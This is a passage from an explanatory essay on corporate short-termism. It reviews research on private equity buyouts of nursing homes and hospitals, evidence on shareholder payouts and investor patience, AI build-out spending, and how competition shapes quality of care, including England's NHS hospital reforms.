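The 2-point rise is 11 percent of the average death rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.6 to 3.3 points. Gupta and colleagues calculated that the rise amounts to 22,500 extra deaths over twelve years. Based on the confidence interval, the number could be from about 7,000 to 38,000. The version published in 2024 also reports a rise of 11 percent.

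The method works only if patients who live nearer to these homes are not sicker in some way the researchers missed. The two groups had almost the same age, illnesses and rate of dementia on admission. When the researchers pretended that the buyouts had happened three years earlier, they found no effect on deaths. Other versions of the analysis gave increases of 1.8 to 4.3 points, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

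The gap between the two methods' results is still surprising. If a buyout raised every patient's risk of death by 2 points, the patients the homes admitted afterwards must have been about 1.7 points less likely to die for reasons missing from detailed medical records, which would be a large hidden change. Alternatively, buyouts may have done more harm to patients who went to the nearest home. The researchers estimated a similar average effect for all the patients in their sample, but that estimate required further assumptions, and the patients most reluctant to use these homes seemed to come to no harm in them.

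After the buyouts, nursing assistants and licensed practical nurses, who do most of the bedside work, together spent about five minutes less per patient each day, a fall of 3 percent. Registered nurses, who are more highly trained, spent over two minutes more. Earlier research suggests that the loss of bedside time would raise the death rate by about 0.25 percentage points, only an eighth of the estimated increase.

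Antipsychotic drugs might explain some of the rest. An early version of the study, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?* (2021), found that going to one of these homes made patients 50 percent more likely to take antipsychotics. Doctors discourage these drugs for older people because they are linked to higher mortality, but a home with too few staff may use them to calm patients. The revised study leaves this result out of its main findings. It reports that 9 percent of patients took the drugs in homes owned by private equity and 10 percent did elsewhere. These raw averages do not disprove the earlier estimate, but that estimate deserves less weight than the result on deaths.

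Medicare probably paid more for this care. After a buyout, homes lengthened some stays that would otherwise have been very short, and Medicare pays the full cost of the first 20 days. The homes' interest payments more than tripled, their rent rose by 77 percent and their management fees rose by 6 percent, so the funds could earn money from the homes even though reported profit did not change.

The effects may extend to people who live in nursing homes permanently. Braun and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Private Equity Investment in US Nursing Homes*, found that emergency visits that good routine care can often prevent rose by 13 percent in private equity homes relative to other for-profit homes, and hospital admissions of the same kind rose by 10 percent. These figures do not adjust for differences between residents, and the confidence interval for admissions barely excluded zero.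 However, Gupta and colleagues cite a study of five chains in Ohio that also used distance and found little evidence of worse care for long-stay residents, though it did not examine deaths.

### Complications and deaths in hospitals

In 2023 Kannan, Bruch and Song compared changes at hospitals after private equity firms bought them with changes at hospitals that the firms did not buy. Complications among Medicare patients, such as falls and infections, rose by 25.4 percent at the acquired hospitals relative to the others, according to *Corporate Profits and the Health of Americans*. Harvard Medical School's *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity* describes these complications as preventable and reports that staff cuts were a likely cause.

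Kannan and colleagues examined staffing in a second study, published in 2025. It covered about 1 million emergency visits and 121,000 intensive-care stays at 49 acquired hospitals, and 6.2 million visits and 760,000 stays at 293 similar hospitals, according to HealthDay's *Drop in Hospital Salaries, Staffing Reported After Private Equity Acquisitions* (2025). HCN's *Hospital Staffing and Patient Outcomes After Private Equity Acquisition* reports that after a buyout, salary spending fell by 18 percent in emergency departments and 16 percent in intensive care, and the hospitals employed 11.6 percent fewer full-time staff overall.

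Deaths in emergency departments rose by 13 percent, from 52 to 59 per 10,000 visits, according to DOTmed. Deaths in intensive care units did not change significantly, although these units had also lost staff. Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds* reports that both departments transferred more patients to other hospitals, particularly the sickest. If some of these patients died after the transfer, the death rates at the acquired hospitals would understate the harm.

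The number of visits is very large, but only 49 hospitals changed owners, so a few unusual buyouts could affect the result. Patient Safety Learning's *Hospital staffing and patient outcomes after private equity acquisition* (2025) reports that the researchers concluded only that lower staffing "may explain" the deaths and transfers.

Private equity firms more often buy hospitals in good financial health, according to research cited in *The Government Built It, and the Private Sector Came*, although they often present a purchase as a rescue. This makes it less likely that care got worse because the hospitals were already about to fail. Patients' opinions of their care also worsened with each year after a purchase, compared with opinions at other hospitals, according to BIDMC's *Study Shows Patient Care Experience Worsened After Private Equity Acquisition of Hospitals* (2025). A brief disruption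 while new managers took over would not produce that pattern.

*Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions* (Cerullo et al., 2022) examined more than 21 million Medicare patients hospitalized with one of five conditions. Among heart attack patients, private equity ownership was associated with a death rate 1.1 percentage points lower in hospital and 1.4 points lower after 30 days. The study found no significant differences for the other four conditions.

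Heart attack treatment may depend more on equipment and specialist procedures, which a new owner could improve while cutting staff elsewhere, but nobody has shown that this explains the difference. The mix of patients may also have changed. *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health* (Jiao, 2025) compared 66 acquired hospitals with 290 others and found that the acquired hospitals' share of births covered by Medicaid fell by 12 percent. A hospital that attracts or accepts fewer poor patients can report better results even if its care hasn't improved.

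Results from one kind of care may not apply to another. *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* (Dixit, Philips and colleagues, 2026) found that after private equity firms bought primary care practices, hospital admissions showed no meaningful change and emergency visits fell modestly.

### Competition and published ratings

Private equity owners may respond more strongly than other owners to whatever earns them money, including good care when patients can recognize it. *Private Equity, Consumers, and Competition* (Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, 2026) tested this by comparing each of 1,001 nursing homes that private equity firms had bought with up to five other for-profit homes that had similar staffing and faced similar local competition.

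They converted hours of nursing into dollars using national average wages. On average, buyouts raised the use of registered nurses by 14 percent and reduced the use of less qualified staff, with no clear change in the total. But the total depended on how many rival homes were nearby, and it changed over time:

| Years | Change in nursing per patient per day, most competitive third of markets | Change in least competitive third |
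|---|---|---|
| Up to 2006 | +$0.49 (standard error $1.50) | −$3.40 ($1.04) |
| 2007–2008 | +$1.80 ($1.32) | −$0.58 ($0.87) |
| 2009 onwards | +$2.96 ($0.80) | +$1.58 ($1.09) |

The average home provided about $62 of nursing per patient per day. Only the fall of $3.40 and the rise of $2.96 are clearly different from zero. Funds usually bought chains with homes in many places, and the pattern also appeared among homes bought in the same deal. The pattern is therefore unlikely to have arisen because better funds bought homes in more competitive areas.

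Two events separate the three periods. The ManorCare deal brought hostile press coverage and congressional hearings in 2007, and in December 2008 the government began rating nursing homes from one to five stars. Earlier research had found that patients paid little attention to published data on quality, but the stars were easier to understand. One-star homes typically lost 8 percent of their market share and five-star homes gained over 6 percent.

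After the star ratings appeared, homes owned by private equity reacted more than others, and in ways that suited the rating formula. The government's website displayed a rating for registered nurses but not the one for total staffing. The displayed rating rose by 0.14 stars more at these homes than at others, while the hidden one fell by 0.21 stars. This looks like managing a proxy, but patients may have benefited too, because registered nurses are particularly important for medical care and, judging by the spending figures, total hours of nursing hardly changed.

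Gandhi and colleagues think their results help explain why earlier studies disagreed, but the results fit less well with the rise in deaths that Gupta and colleagues found. Death rates rose by 2.6 percentage points in urban counties and 1.4 points in rural ones, although urban homes probably face more competition. The difference could be due to chance, and whether a county is urban is only a rough measure of local competition. Staffing is also only one part of care, and homes reported their own staffing figures, so more nursing hours in competitive areas do not establish that fewer patients died there.

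### Was a short holding period to blame?

A buyout brings more debt, stronger rewards for profit and an owner who plans to sell, all at once. Gupta and colleagues compared only for-profit homes, so the ordinary profit motive cannot explain their results. The growth of large chains cannot explain them either, because deaths also rose in the five biggest deals, where the chains stayed nearly the same size. But these comparisons cannot separate the effect of a fund's short horizon from that of the unusually strong rewards its managers receive.

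The researchers looked for signs of each cause by comparing different buyouts. Ratings and staffing fell more at homes that had greater financial liabilities per bed before the deal, which suggests that debt matters. However, this measure is a poor guide to how much a home owed because it also included fund balances, which are what remains of a home's assets after subtracting its debts. It also did not measure the new debt from the buyout.

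If a short horizon caused the harm, care should suffer more when an older fund buys a home, because that fund has less time left to repay its investors. The estimated harm was larger for older funds, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Even a new fund expects to sell within several years, so this comparison might miss an effect that all funds share. Inexperience is an unlikely explanation for the harm, since funds that specialized in health care were associated with larger falls in ratings and staffing.

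The evidence on poor measurement is better. Ratings fell only at homes that relied more than average on Medicare, which pays the same for good and bad care. Gandhi and colleagues also found that staffing improved when the government published clearer ratings, a policy change that no individual owner had chosen. They adjusted imperfectly for the extra scrutiny after the ManorCare deal. The star ratings for short stays measured mobility, ulcers and pain, but not deaths, so homes could earn more stars without making patients safer.

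The evidence that patients suffered is much clearer than the evidence that owners gave up long-run value. Admissions rose by 3.3 percent after a buyout, apparently because the homes took patients from rivals. If worse care does not drive patients away, even an owner who planned to keep a home for thirty years could profit from it. ManorCare's bankruptcy shows that a fund can take out cash and leave a company unable to pay its bills. But most of the harm to patients seems to come from poor measurement combined with a strong reward for profit, so longer ownership alone might not prevent it.

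Gupta and colleagues estimate that restricting private equity buyouts of nursing homes would save lives in the short run, but warn that it could discourage people from opening new homes. They suggest paying homes in a way that rewards good outcomes. Gandhi and colleagues recommend that regulators look most closely at buyouts where patients have few alternatives, and make quality easier to compare. In May 2026 the American College of Physicians published proposals for regulating private equity in health care (cited in AJMC, 2026).

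Regulators would also need to know who owns each home. Recent estimates of private equity's share of American nursing homes range from 5 to 13 percent, according to the Private Equity Stakeholder Project (2025), a campaign group. The group thinks the higher figure is more likely because complicated ownership structures make many of these investments hard to trace.

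## Is corporate short-termism overstated?

Buyout funds make companies take on a lot of debt, and deaths appear to have risen in the nursing homes they bought. But Michael Jensen thought debt could help with a different problem, which is that managers tend to waste cash when they have more than their good projects need. Other sceptics accept that short-termism exists but doubt it does much harm, because they find no sign of it in economy-wide figures.

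### Does shareholder pressure prevent waste?

*Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen, 1986) defines free cash flow as the cash left after a firm has funded every project worth more than it costs. Shareholders would be better off receiving this money, but managers have reasons to keep it and expand the company. Growth gives them more power, usually raises their pay, and creates senior jobs into which they can promote their staff. Strong competition limits such waste, so the problem is worst at firms with unusually profitable businesses.

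Managers can promise higher dividends but later break the promise. If the firm instead borrows to buy back its shares, it must pay the interest or risk bankruptcy. Jensen thought this discipline suited mature firms with plenty of cash, not fast-growing ones, and accepted that too much debt is costly.

His main example was the American oil industry. Crude oil prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, so oil companies had far more cash just as demand for oil began to fall, but they kept exploring. By one set of estimates for 1982 to 1984, each dollar they spent on finding and developing oil produced future cash worth from less than 60 cents to 90 cents. They also bought businesses they knew little about, such as a retailer (Mobil) and an office equipment maker (Exxon). Their share prices tended to fall when they announced more exploration, whereas share prices in other industries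 rose on news of more investment. Takeovers, and the threat of them, eventually forced the industry to cut back, and shareholders gained more than $17 billion from three mergers alone.

In a later article, *The Modern Industrial Revolution, Exit, and Control Systems*, Jensen estimated that General Motors lost over $100 billion on research and capital spending between 1980 and 1990. He calculated what the firm would have been worth if it had put its research budget, and any capital spending beyond replacing old equipment, into investments of similar risk earning about 10 percent a year. Because a carmaker that did no research would fall behind its rivals, he also ran the calculation assuming that its shares would be worthless by the end of the decade. These estimates, made with hindsight, suggest that General Motors spent its money badly, but not that its managers could have known this in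 1980.

Terry's estimate that earnings pressure raises the average firm's value fits Jensen's view. But the same pressure that could stop an oil company from drilling a useless well could also stop a repair chain from training its staff.

In *The Free Cash Flow Theory of Takeovers*, Jensen believed that some managers were short-sighted, especially if they owned few shares and their pay depended on accounting profit, but he rejected the idea that investors were. Start-ups with hardly any profit could sell shares to the public. SEC economists studied 324 firms and found that firms did not cut research when institutions such as pension funds bought more of their shares, and that firms doing a lot of research were no more likely to be taken over. Corporate research spending rose by 14 percent in 1984 and by 10 percent in each of the next two years, when takeovers were at record levels.

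This is good evidence against blaming impatient investors, but short-termism arises in Stein's model even when investors are patient, and more patience can make it worse. In the earlier example, a manager who sold 5 percent of his shares had a hurdle rate of 45 percent when shareholders required a return of 10 percent. If they required only 5 percent, his hurdle rate would rise to 66 percent, because investors who value the future more will pay more for each dollar of profit they expect to last.

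### Where is the damage to the economy?

Roe (2018) agreed in *Stock Market Short-Termism's Impact* that investors were trading shares more often and that activist shareholders had become more common. He argued that if these changes were crippling the economy, American firms would be cutting capital spending faster than firms in countries that rely less on stock markets. They would also be running out of cash and doing less research, and innovative companies would struggle to attract investors.

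He found none of this. Capital spending had fallen across the developed world, not just in the United States, and in early 2018 American factories still had more spare capacity than before the 2008–2009 recession. Firms were buying back more shares, but they were also borrowing more at low interest rates, and their cash holdings were growing. The five most valuable American companies were technology firms that invested heavily in research.

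The argument from rising research spending is the weakest of these, because a national total can grow while many firms give up good projects. Suppose ten firms each spend $100 million on research. One has a breakthrough and raises its budget to $500 million, while each of the others drops a worthwhile $10 million project to reach an earnings target. Total research spending rises by 31 percent, even though nine of the ten firms have harmed themselves. Roe acknowledged that totals could hide such losses, but said that nobody had shown them to be large.

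The effects of short-termism could matter and still be too small to notice. Terry estimated that earnings pressure slows growth from about 2.05 to 2 percent a year. After 35 years, that difference would leave output about 1.7 percent lower. That is a lot of money, but nobody could detect it from a chart of national output. Roe's evidence is therefore strong against claims of economic ruin, which were his main target, but much weaker against an estimate like Terry's.

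Kaplan (2018), in *Are US Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, observed that critics had been accusing American companies of short-termism for at least 35 years. In the early 1980s, the Harvard professors Robert Hayes and William Abernathy accused them of serving existing markets instead of creating new ones. If the critics were right, the damage should have appeared long ago. In an article for Chicago Booth, Kaplan noted that American companies had instead increased their profits over 30 years. He thought critics could explain this only if short-termism had worsened very recently, which would contradict their decades of complaints.

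His argument works better against the claim that short-termism is getting worse than against the claim that it does constant harm. Suppose short-termism always reduces profits by 5 percent. Profits that would have doubled from $100 billion to $200 billion instead double from $95 billion to $190 billion, so the growth rate doesn't reveal the loss. If the damage grew from 5 to 25 percent, profits would rise only to $150 billion, and the slowdown would be much easier to see. Even then, weaker competition or cheaper borrowing, for example, could raise profits and hide the damage.

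Kaplan also looked at the returns of venture capital funds, which finance young companies, and of private equity funds. If listed firms were rejecting good long-term projects, these funds should have been able to buy them cheaply and earn high returns. He found little long-term evidence of such returns. However, funds that compete for the same bargains will bid up the price, so founders and sellers may receive most of the gain. A venture capital fund also cannot finance the staff training that another company has abandoned.

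### Do buybacks leave firms short of cash?

In 2015 Larry Fink, the head of the investment firm BlackRock, complained that companies were paying out money to shareholders while investing too little in innovation, skills and equipment. Fried and Wang (2018) calculated in *Short-Termism and Capital Flows* that from 2007 to 2016 the firms in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, spent 96 percent of their profits on dividends and buybacks.

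But companies also issue new shares, and Fried and Wang subtracted these to find how much money shareholders received overall:

Net payouts = dividends + buybacks − new shares issued

| 2007 to 2016 | S&P 500 firms | All listed American firms |
|---|---|---|
| Dividends and buybacks | $7.0 trillion | about $8 trillion |
| New shares issued | $3.3 trillion | $4.7 trillion |
| Net payouts | $3.7 trillion | $3.3 trillion |
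| Net payouts as a share of profit | 50% | 41% |
| Net payouts as a share of profit before research costs | 41.5% | 33% |

The last row adds research spending, after tax, back to profit, because accountants have already subtracted this investment from the reported figure.

Firms gave many of the new shares to employees instead of selling them. Suppose a company gives an employee a share and she sells it for $100. The company could have sold the share itself and paid her the $100 in wages, with the same result for everyone. Listed firms issued about $2.3 trillion of shares to employees and sold $1.6 trillion for cash. Counting only the buybacks would therefore treat much of what firms paid their staff as a payment to shareholders.

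Firms outside the S&P 500, which are usually younger, took in $407 billion more from shareholders than they paid out. Davydiuk, in *How Risky Are US Corporate Assets?*, found that companies' net payouts to shareholders were negative about a third of the time between 1975 and 2017.

Listed firms did not seem to be short of funds. Their cash and short-term investments grew from $3.3 trillion in 2007 to $4.9 trillion in 2016, and their research and capital spending, as a share of sales, approached levels last seen in the late-1990s boom. Some of their funds came from borrowing, which by a rough estimate equaled about a third of their net payouts to shareholders.

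Michel and Kruse (2026), in *Doing Away with Quarterly Reporting*, cite more recent evidence that buybacks may even encourage investment. They write for the Cato Institute, which argues for less regulation. Tobin and Wang found that corporate investment rose by 8 to 10 percent after 17 countries legalized buybacks. Investors may be more willing to fund a company that can easily return money it doesn't need. But if those countries also made other financial reforms at the time, buybacks may not explain the whole increase.

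Fried and Wang add that shareholders can invest the money they receive in private companies, which employ almost 70 percent of American workers. Small firms backed by private equity, rather than the large listed oil companies, developed fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas from rock. Venture capital and private equity funds were raising more than $200 billion a year, although it is hard to trace how much of this came from buybacks. The economy does not lose when money moves to a better use, but the new investment cannot replace everything the original firm gives up, such as an old manufacturer's relationships with its customers.

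Fried and Wang make a convincing case that buybacks did not drain American companies of cash. They acknowledge that they did not examine whether shareholder pressure leads some firms to pay out too much. Firms with plenty of cash also still face pressure to meet earnings targets, because spending on training reduces this year's profit however much they have in the bank.

### Have investors become less patient?

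In *Are US firms and markets becoming more short-term oriented?*, Sampson and Shi (2018) disagree with the sceptics. They estimated how heavily investors discounted the future dividends and values of American listed firms, and found that the discount grew between 1980 and 2013, both on average and within most firms. Over the same years, American corporate research spending rose from $31 billion to $297 billion a year.

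Extra discounting can make a large difference. In one example, an investment costs $60 and pays $10 a year. With normal discounting, it has paid for itself by the ninth year. If investors discount the future by an extra 5 percent a year, it doesn't pay for itself until the fifteenth year, and if they discount it by an extra 10 percent, it never does.

Investors applied a smaller discount to firms that spent more on research and equipment, and a larger one to firms whose institutional shareholders traded often, as one would expect if the estimate captures impatience. But nobody can directly observe what dividends investors expect. Investors who were more worried about a firm's future than the researchers assumed would wrongly appear impatient. The discount rose after the technology bubble of 1999–2000 and the 2007–2008 financial crisis, when investors had good reason to worry.

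CFA Institute's *Corporate Myopia* (2025) notes that investment did not rise after Britain stopped requiring quarterly reports. It also calculated that American shares cost an average of 42.5 times current annual earnings, and concluded from this that short-term results cannot be investors' main concern. However, investors may pay this much because they expect profits to grow very soon. If a firm's earnings rise tenfold in three years, a share bought at 42.5 times today's earnings will have cost only about four times the new earnings. Some of the highest prices were for technology companies, whose shares had risen on optimism about AI.

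### Do long-term firms perform better?

McKinsey used its index of corporate horizons to compare 615 American listed companies in *Measuring the Economic Impact of Short-Termism* (2017). From 2001 to 2014, revenue grew 47 percent more and earnings 36 percent more at the firms it classed as long-term than at the others. This looks like strong evidence that short-termism is costly.

The index selects firms partly by their success. One indicator is investment relative to depreciation, but a firm with booming sales needs more factories and equipment, so success may have caused the investment. Another indicator gives a firm a better score if its profit has not grown faster than its revenue. Fast revenue growth therefore helps a firm count as long-term, so the long-term firms could have had faster revenue growth, as they did, even if planning further ahead had no effect.

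### Do share prices penalize research cuts?

If investors can recognize a harmful cut to research, managers should have less to gain from making one. Tong and Zhang (2024), in *Do Capital Markets Punish Managerial Myopia?*, tested this on American firms from 1996 to 2017. They chose firms whose earnings before tax and research costs had fallen by an amount that cutting research by up to 20 percent could offset. In 825 cases, the firm cut research and matched or beat the previous year's earnings, while in 1,753 it did not cut research and earned less.

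Over the five days around the earnings announcement, share prices fell by an average of 0.8 percent at firms that had cut research and rose by 0.5 percent at those that had not. After adjusting for the size of the earnings surprise and other differences, Tong and Zhang put the gap at 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points. The penalty was clear only at firms where institutions that actively pick stocks owned a relatively large stake. It disappeared at firms that investors valued at no more than the book value of their assets, a sign that these firms may have been investing too much. This fits Jensen's view that some cuts are welcome.

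Chief executives who cut research received larger bonuses, which may explain why they did it. Their boards may have rewarded them for a decision that reduced the company's value.

The fall in share prices might have another cause, such as the failure of a promising drug, which would both end a research programme and worsen the firm's prospects. Tong and Zhang acknowledge that they cannot rule out such hidden differences. By contrast, Aghamolla and colleagues found that share prices rose when firms cut research to just meet analysts' forecasts. But they studied firms whose shares had fallen because of a scandal elsewhere, and these firms may have needed to prove they were healthy.

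Investors could also see the cuts that Tong and Zhang studied, because almost every firm in their sample published its research spending on the day it announced its earnings. A penalty for cutting research is therefore weak evidence that investors also penalize cuts to training or customer service, which rarely appear separately in the accounts.

### AI spending as a test of patience

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, much of it on AI, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). The total includes data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, as well as some unrelated items. The build-out has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, which here means that they are spending more on their operations and new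 equipment than their businesses bring in. Jensen defines free cash flow differently.

If investors cared only about this year's cash, they would not have let these companies spend so much. The spending is therefore strong evidence against the claim that investors always refuse to wait, at least for large companies with a popular plan. It is weaker evidence that investors are judging the long run well. They may be too optimistic about AI, or expect it to pay off quickly. In Bebchuk and Stole's model, firms invest too much when investors can see how much they spend but not how productive the spending is. The oil companies Jensen studied also spent heavily while their industry had plenty of cash, and wasted much of it.

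Data centres are also a poor test of the pressure to meet earnings targets, because the cost of buildings and equipment, unlike the cost of customer support, is spread over several years in a company's accounts.

Investors can read about a new data centre in the news and find its cost in the accounts. It is much harder for them to find out whether customers who ask for help get useful answers, or whether experienced engineers have time to train new ones. A company could spend record sums on AI and still let the unmeasured quality of its support and training decline to protect its quarterly profit.

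## Does competition between firms curb short-termism or intensify it?

Economists have theories of how competition could curb short-termism and how it could intensify it, and evidence for both. A company that lets its customer support decline may lose customers to a more careful rival. If managers fear this enough, competition could protect long-run value without any help from investors. But the rival might neglect its support too, use the savings to cut prices, and win the customers anyway.

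### Competition as a check on managers

Hart (1983), in *The Market Mechanism as an Incentive Scheme*, described an industry in which owners run some firms and hired managers run others. Suppose a manager keeps his job as long as profit reaches $10 million, and cheaper parts then save every firm $3 million. Without rivals, he could let $3 million of waste build up and still make $10 million. But the owner-run firms respond to cheaper parts by producing more, which pushes down prices, so he has to keep his costs low to reach the target. Scharfstein (1988) showed that competition can instead increase waste when managers also care about earning more than the minimum.

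Schmidt (1997), in *Managerial Incentives and Product Market Competition*, argued that competition makes bankruptcy more likely, so a manager who wants to keep his job works harder. But competition also reduces profits, which can leave owners with less to gain from paying him to cut costs. Overall, competition could increase or reduce his effort.

In these models, the manager can only work harder or slack off. A real manager who is short of his $10 million could also skip staff training, and comparing firms with their rivals may even strengthen the temptation to do so. Suppose a cold winter brings extra work to every repair chain. Investors who compare the chains can tell that part of each one's profit was luck, so they put more weight on the rest. If this comparison removes three-quarters of the transitory variation in profit, k in Stein's model rises from 0.5 to 2 and the weight on current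 earnings rises from 0.5 to 0.73. The manager's hurdle rate then rises from 45 to 58 percent, provided the comparison does not also reveal that he is borrowing from future earnings.

There is nonetheless good evidence that competition limits waste. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* (Giroud and Mueller, 2010) found that profitability then fell in industries with little competition, where wages, overheads and input costs rose. Firms in competitive industries showed no significant change. Share prices followed the same pattern when newspapers first reported the laws. In a later study, Giroud and Mueller found that firms with weak shareholder rights made more bad acquisitions, but only in industries with little competition.

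This supports Jensen's view that strong competition limits managers' ability to waste money, but it is less informative about short-termism. Some of the extra wages and overheads might have paid for useful training, although the fall in share prices suggests investors did not think so. In Stein's model, a weaker threat of takeover should also have encouraged long-term investment, but any benefit was apparently too small to offset the extra waste.

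*Innovation and Institutional Ownership* (Aghion, Van Reenen and Zingales, 2013) reports some evidence that competition can also make managers more cautious. American firms produced more patents, weighted by later citations, when institutional investors owned more of their shares, and this link was stronger in competitive industries. If institutions only stopped managers from being lazy, the link should have been weakest in those industries, because competition already discourages laziness.

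They argue that research can fail through bad luck, and that a manager in a competitive industry has more reason to fear for his job when it does. Large owners who follow the firm closely can distinguish bad luck from bad management. Boards were indeed less likely to dismiss a chief executive after a fall in profit when institutions owned more of the firm. Institutions may have picked innovative firms to begin with, so the researchers also looked at firms that joined the S&P 500, whose shares index funds then have to buy. They still found more innovation.

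### When careful firms cannot compete

Suppose good advice adds $5 to the cost of a repair and is worth $8 to the customer. If customers can tell which shops give good advice, more competition pushes every shop towards giving it, because a shop that stops will lose business. If customers cannot tell, more competition pushes every shop towards dropping it, because a shop that stops can charge $5 less, and its rivals must do the same or lose customers.

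Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, applied similar reasoning to several practices, including child labour and bribery. A factory that employs children has lower costs than one that refuses to, so competition can drive the second factory out of business even if its owner is no greedier. Shleifer also discussed firms that inflate their earnings. The resulting higher share price lets them raise money more cheaply and buy other companies with their shares, which puts pressure on honest rivals to do the same. He was not arguing for less competition, because he thought competition makes societies richer over time and richer people are more willing to pay for ethical behaviour.

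In a theoretical model, Thanassoulis (2022) found that markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by specializing in a niche. A shop known for restoring old machines, for example, does not have to match the cheapest repair in town. These markets are also safe if the misconduct provokes an emotional reaction in the people who would have to commit it.

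### How competition for staff spreads bonuses

Firms also compete for employees. In *Bonus Culture*, Bénabou and Tirole (2016) showed that this competition can lead firms to pay too much for measured results, even if each firm understands the harm. Their model combines the problem of unmeasured work with employers' inability to tell how talented applicants are.

Suppose a talented technician finishes 1,500 repairs a year and is worth $80,000 to a repair shop, while an ordinary one finishes 1,000 and is worth $60,000. Shops compete for staff until pay equals what each technician is worth. The ideal bonus is $10 a repair, because a larger one would lead technicians to neglect giving advice. Ordinary technicians can earn $60,000 anywhere, from a salary of $50,000 and $10,000 in bonuses. A shop that wants to hire the talented ones has to offer them $80,000, which it can do in several ways:

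| Offer | Talented technician's pay | Ordinary technician's pay if he takes the same offer |
|---|---|---|
| $65,000 salary and $10 a repair | $80,000 | $75,000 |
| $42,500 salary and $25 a repair | $80,000 | $67,500 |
| $20,000 salary and $40 a repair | $80,000 | $60,000 |

The best way to divide a technician's time is the first offer, but ordinary technicians would apply for it too, and the shop would lose $15,000 on each one it hired. Only the $40 bonus keeps them away. The talented technicians accept it because they expect to finish many repairs, and then they hurry through their work and stop giving advice. (The figures leave out this change in behaviour, which would make the talented technicians somewhat less valuable.)

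Every shop might prefer smaller bonuses across the industry, but a shop that cuts only its own will attract the wrong applicants if it raises salaries to compensate, and lose its best staff if it doesn't. Bénabou and Tirole expect that in the real economy, bonuses draw effort away from long-term investment, risk management and cooperation with colleagues.

An employer with no rivals distorts pay in the other direction. It wants to pay talented people less than they are worth, but they can pretend to be ordinary and take the ordinary contract. The employer makes that contract less attractive to them by offering very small bonuses in it, which gives ordinary staff too little reason to work. As competition for staff increases, this problem shrinks at first, but then excessive bonuses for talented staff become the bigger problem. Some competition is therefore better than none, but perfect competition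 can do more harm than a single employer.

A legal limit on bonuses could help. If the law capped bonuses at $10 a repair, shops could no longer separate the two groups. With equal numbers of each, they would pay everyone a salary of $57,500. With bonuses, talented technicians would earn $72,500 and ordinary ones $67,500, and customers would get advice again. Talented technicians would lose money unless the neglect had been costing them more than $7,500 a year. Bénabou and Tirole warn that caps and taxes can create distortions of their own. Their paper shows how the problem can arise but does not estimate how common it is.

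### Two hospital markets in England

England has twice introduced competition between hospitals in its tax-funded National Health Service (NHS). In 1991 the government told local health authorities to buy care for their residents, and hospitals began to compete for the contracts. The government promoted competition until 1995, played it down in 1996 and 1997, and then discouraged it.

Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003), in *Competition and Quality*, compared hospitals with different numbers of rivals within a 30-minute drive, using death rates after heart attacks to measure quality. Death rates were higher where there was more competition, and the gap was widest around 1995, when competition peaked. That timing makes a permanent difference between cities and the countryside a less likely cause. According to Hospital Healthcare, the harm more than offset a 7 percent gain from better technology.

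In the version published in 2008, Propper and colleagues also found that competition reduced waiting times. Hospitals had competed mainly on price, and buyers had little information about quality. Buyers could see how long patients waited but not how well a hospital treated heart attacks, so hospitals seem to have neglected heart attack care to shorten waits.

But heart attack patients do not shop around, so a hospital that treats them badly loses little business. Hospitals might have improved other services, where patients or health authorities were more willing to go elsewhere. If so, overall quality could have risen while heart attack care got worse.

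The government brought competition back in 2006, with different rules:

| | 1990s market | After the 2006 reform |
|---|---|---|
| How hospitals won patients | Contracts with local health authorities | Patients chose from five hospitals |
| Prices | Negotiated | Fixed by the government for each type of treatment |
| Information about quality | Very little | Waiting times, then death and infection rates from 2007 |
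| Waiting times where competition was stronger | Shorter | No clear change |
| Deaths after heart attacks where competition was stronger | Higher | Lower |

The last two rows of the second column come from *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011). Propper worked on the studies of both periods. Both used heart attack deaths, so the choice of outcome cannot explain why their results are opposite.

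The reform applied to all of England at once, but it gave patients little real choice where the next hospital was far away. Gaynor and colleagues therefore compared how death rates changed between 2003 and 2007 in areas with more and less choice. They measured choice with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the hospitals' market shares. If three hospitals treat 60, 30 and 10 percent of an area's patients, the index is:

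60² + 30² + 10² = 4,600

A market with only one hospital would score 10,000 on the index. A good hospital attracts more patients, which raises the index, so using actual market shares could mix up cause and effect. The researchers instead used shares predicted from characteristics such as patients' distance from each hospital.

After the reform, a 10 percent lower index went with a 2.5 percent lower death rate among heart attack patients in hospital. In the example, the index would fall by about that much if the shares shifted from 60, 30 and 10 percent to 53, 34 and 13 percent. The average death rate was 13.2 percent, so this is about three fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. Deaths from all causes were about 0.7 percent lower. Patients also left hospital slightly sooner, and spending did not change.

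The researchers found no effect when they repeated the analysis as if the reform had happened between 2001 and 2003. However, without adjustments for patients, staffing and the health of the local population, the estimate for heart attack deaths in hospital was less than half as large and could have been due to chance. The estimate for deaths from all causes changed less.

*Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) tracked deaths among heart attack patients from 2002 to 2008. On average, 13.8 percent of patients died within 30 days over that period. After mid-2006, this share fell by an extra 0.31 percentage points a year in areas where competition was one standard deviation stronger. The study covered more than 430,000 patients and implied about 900 fewer deaths over three years, according to O'Dowd's *Competition in healthcare can help to save lives,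 study concludes* (2011).

The total benefit was modest, because the reform made hospital markets only slightly less concentrated. The American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016) reports that the published version of Gaynor and colleagues' study valued the lives saved at about $479 million a year. The NHS was then spending about £100 billion a year.

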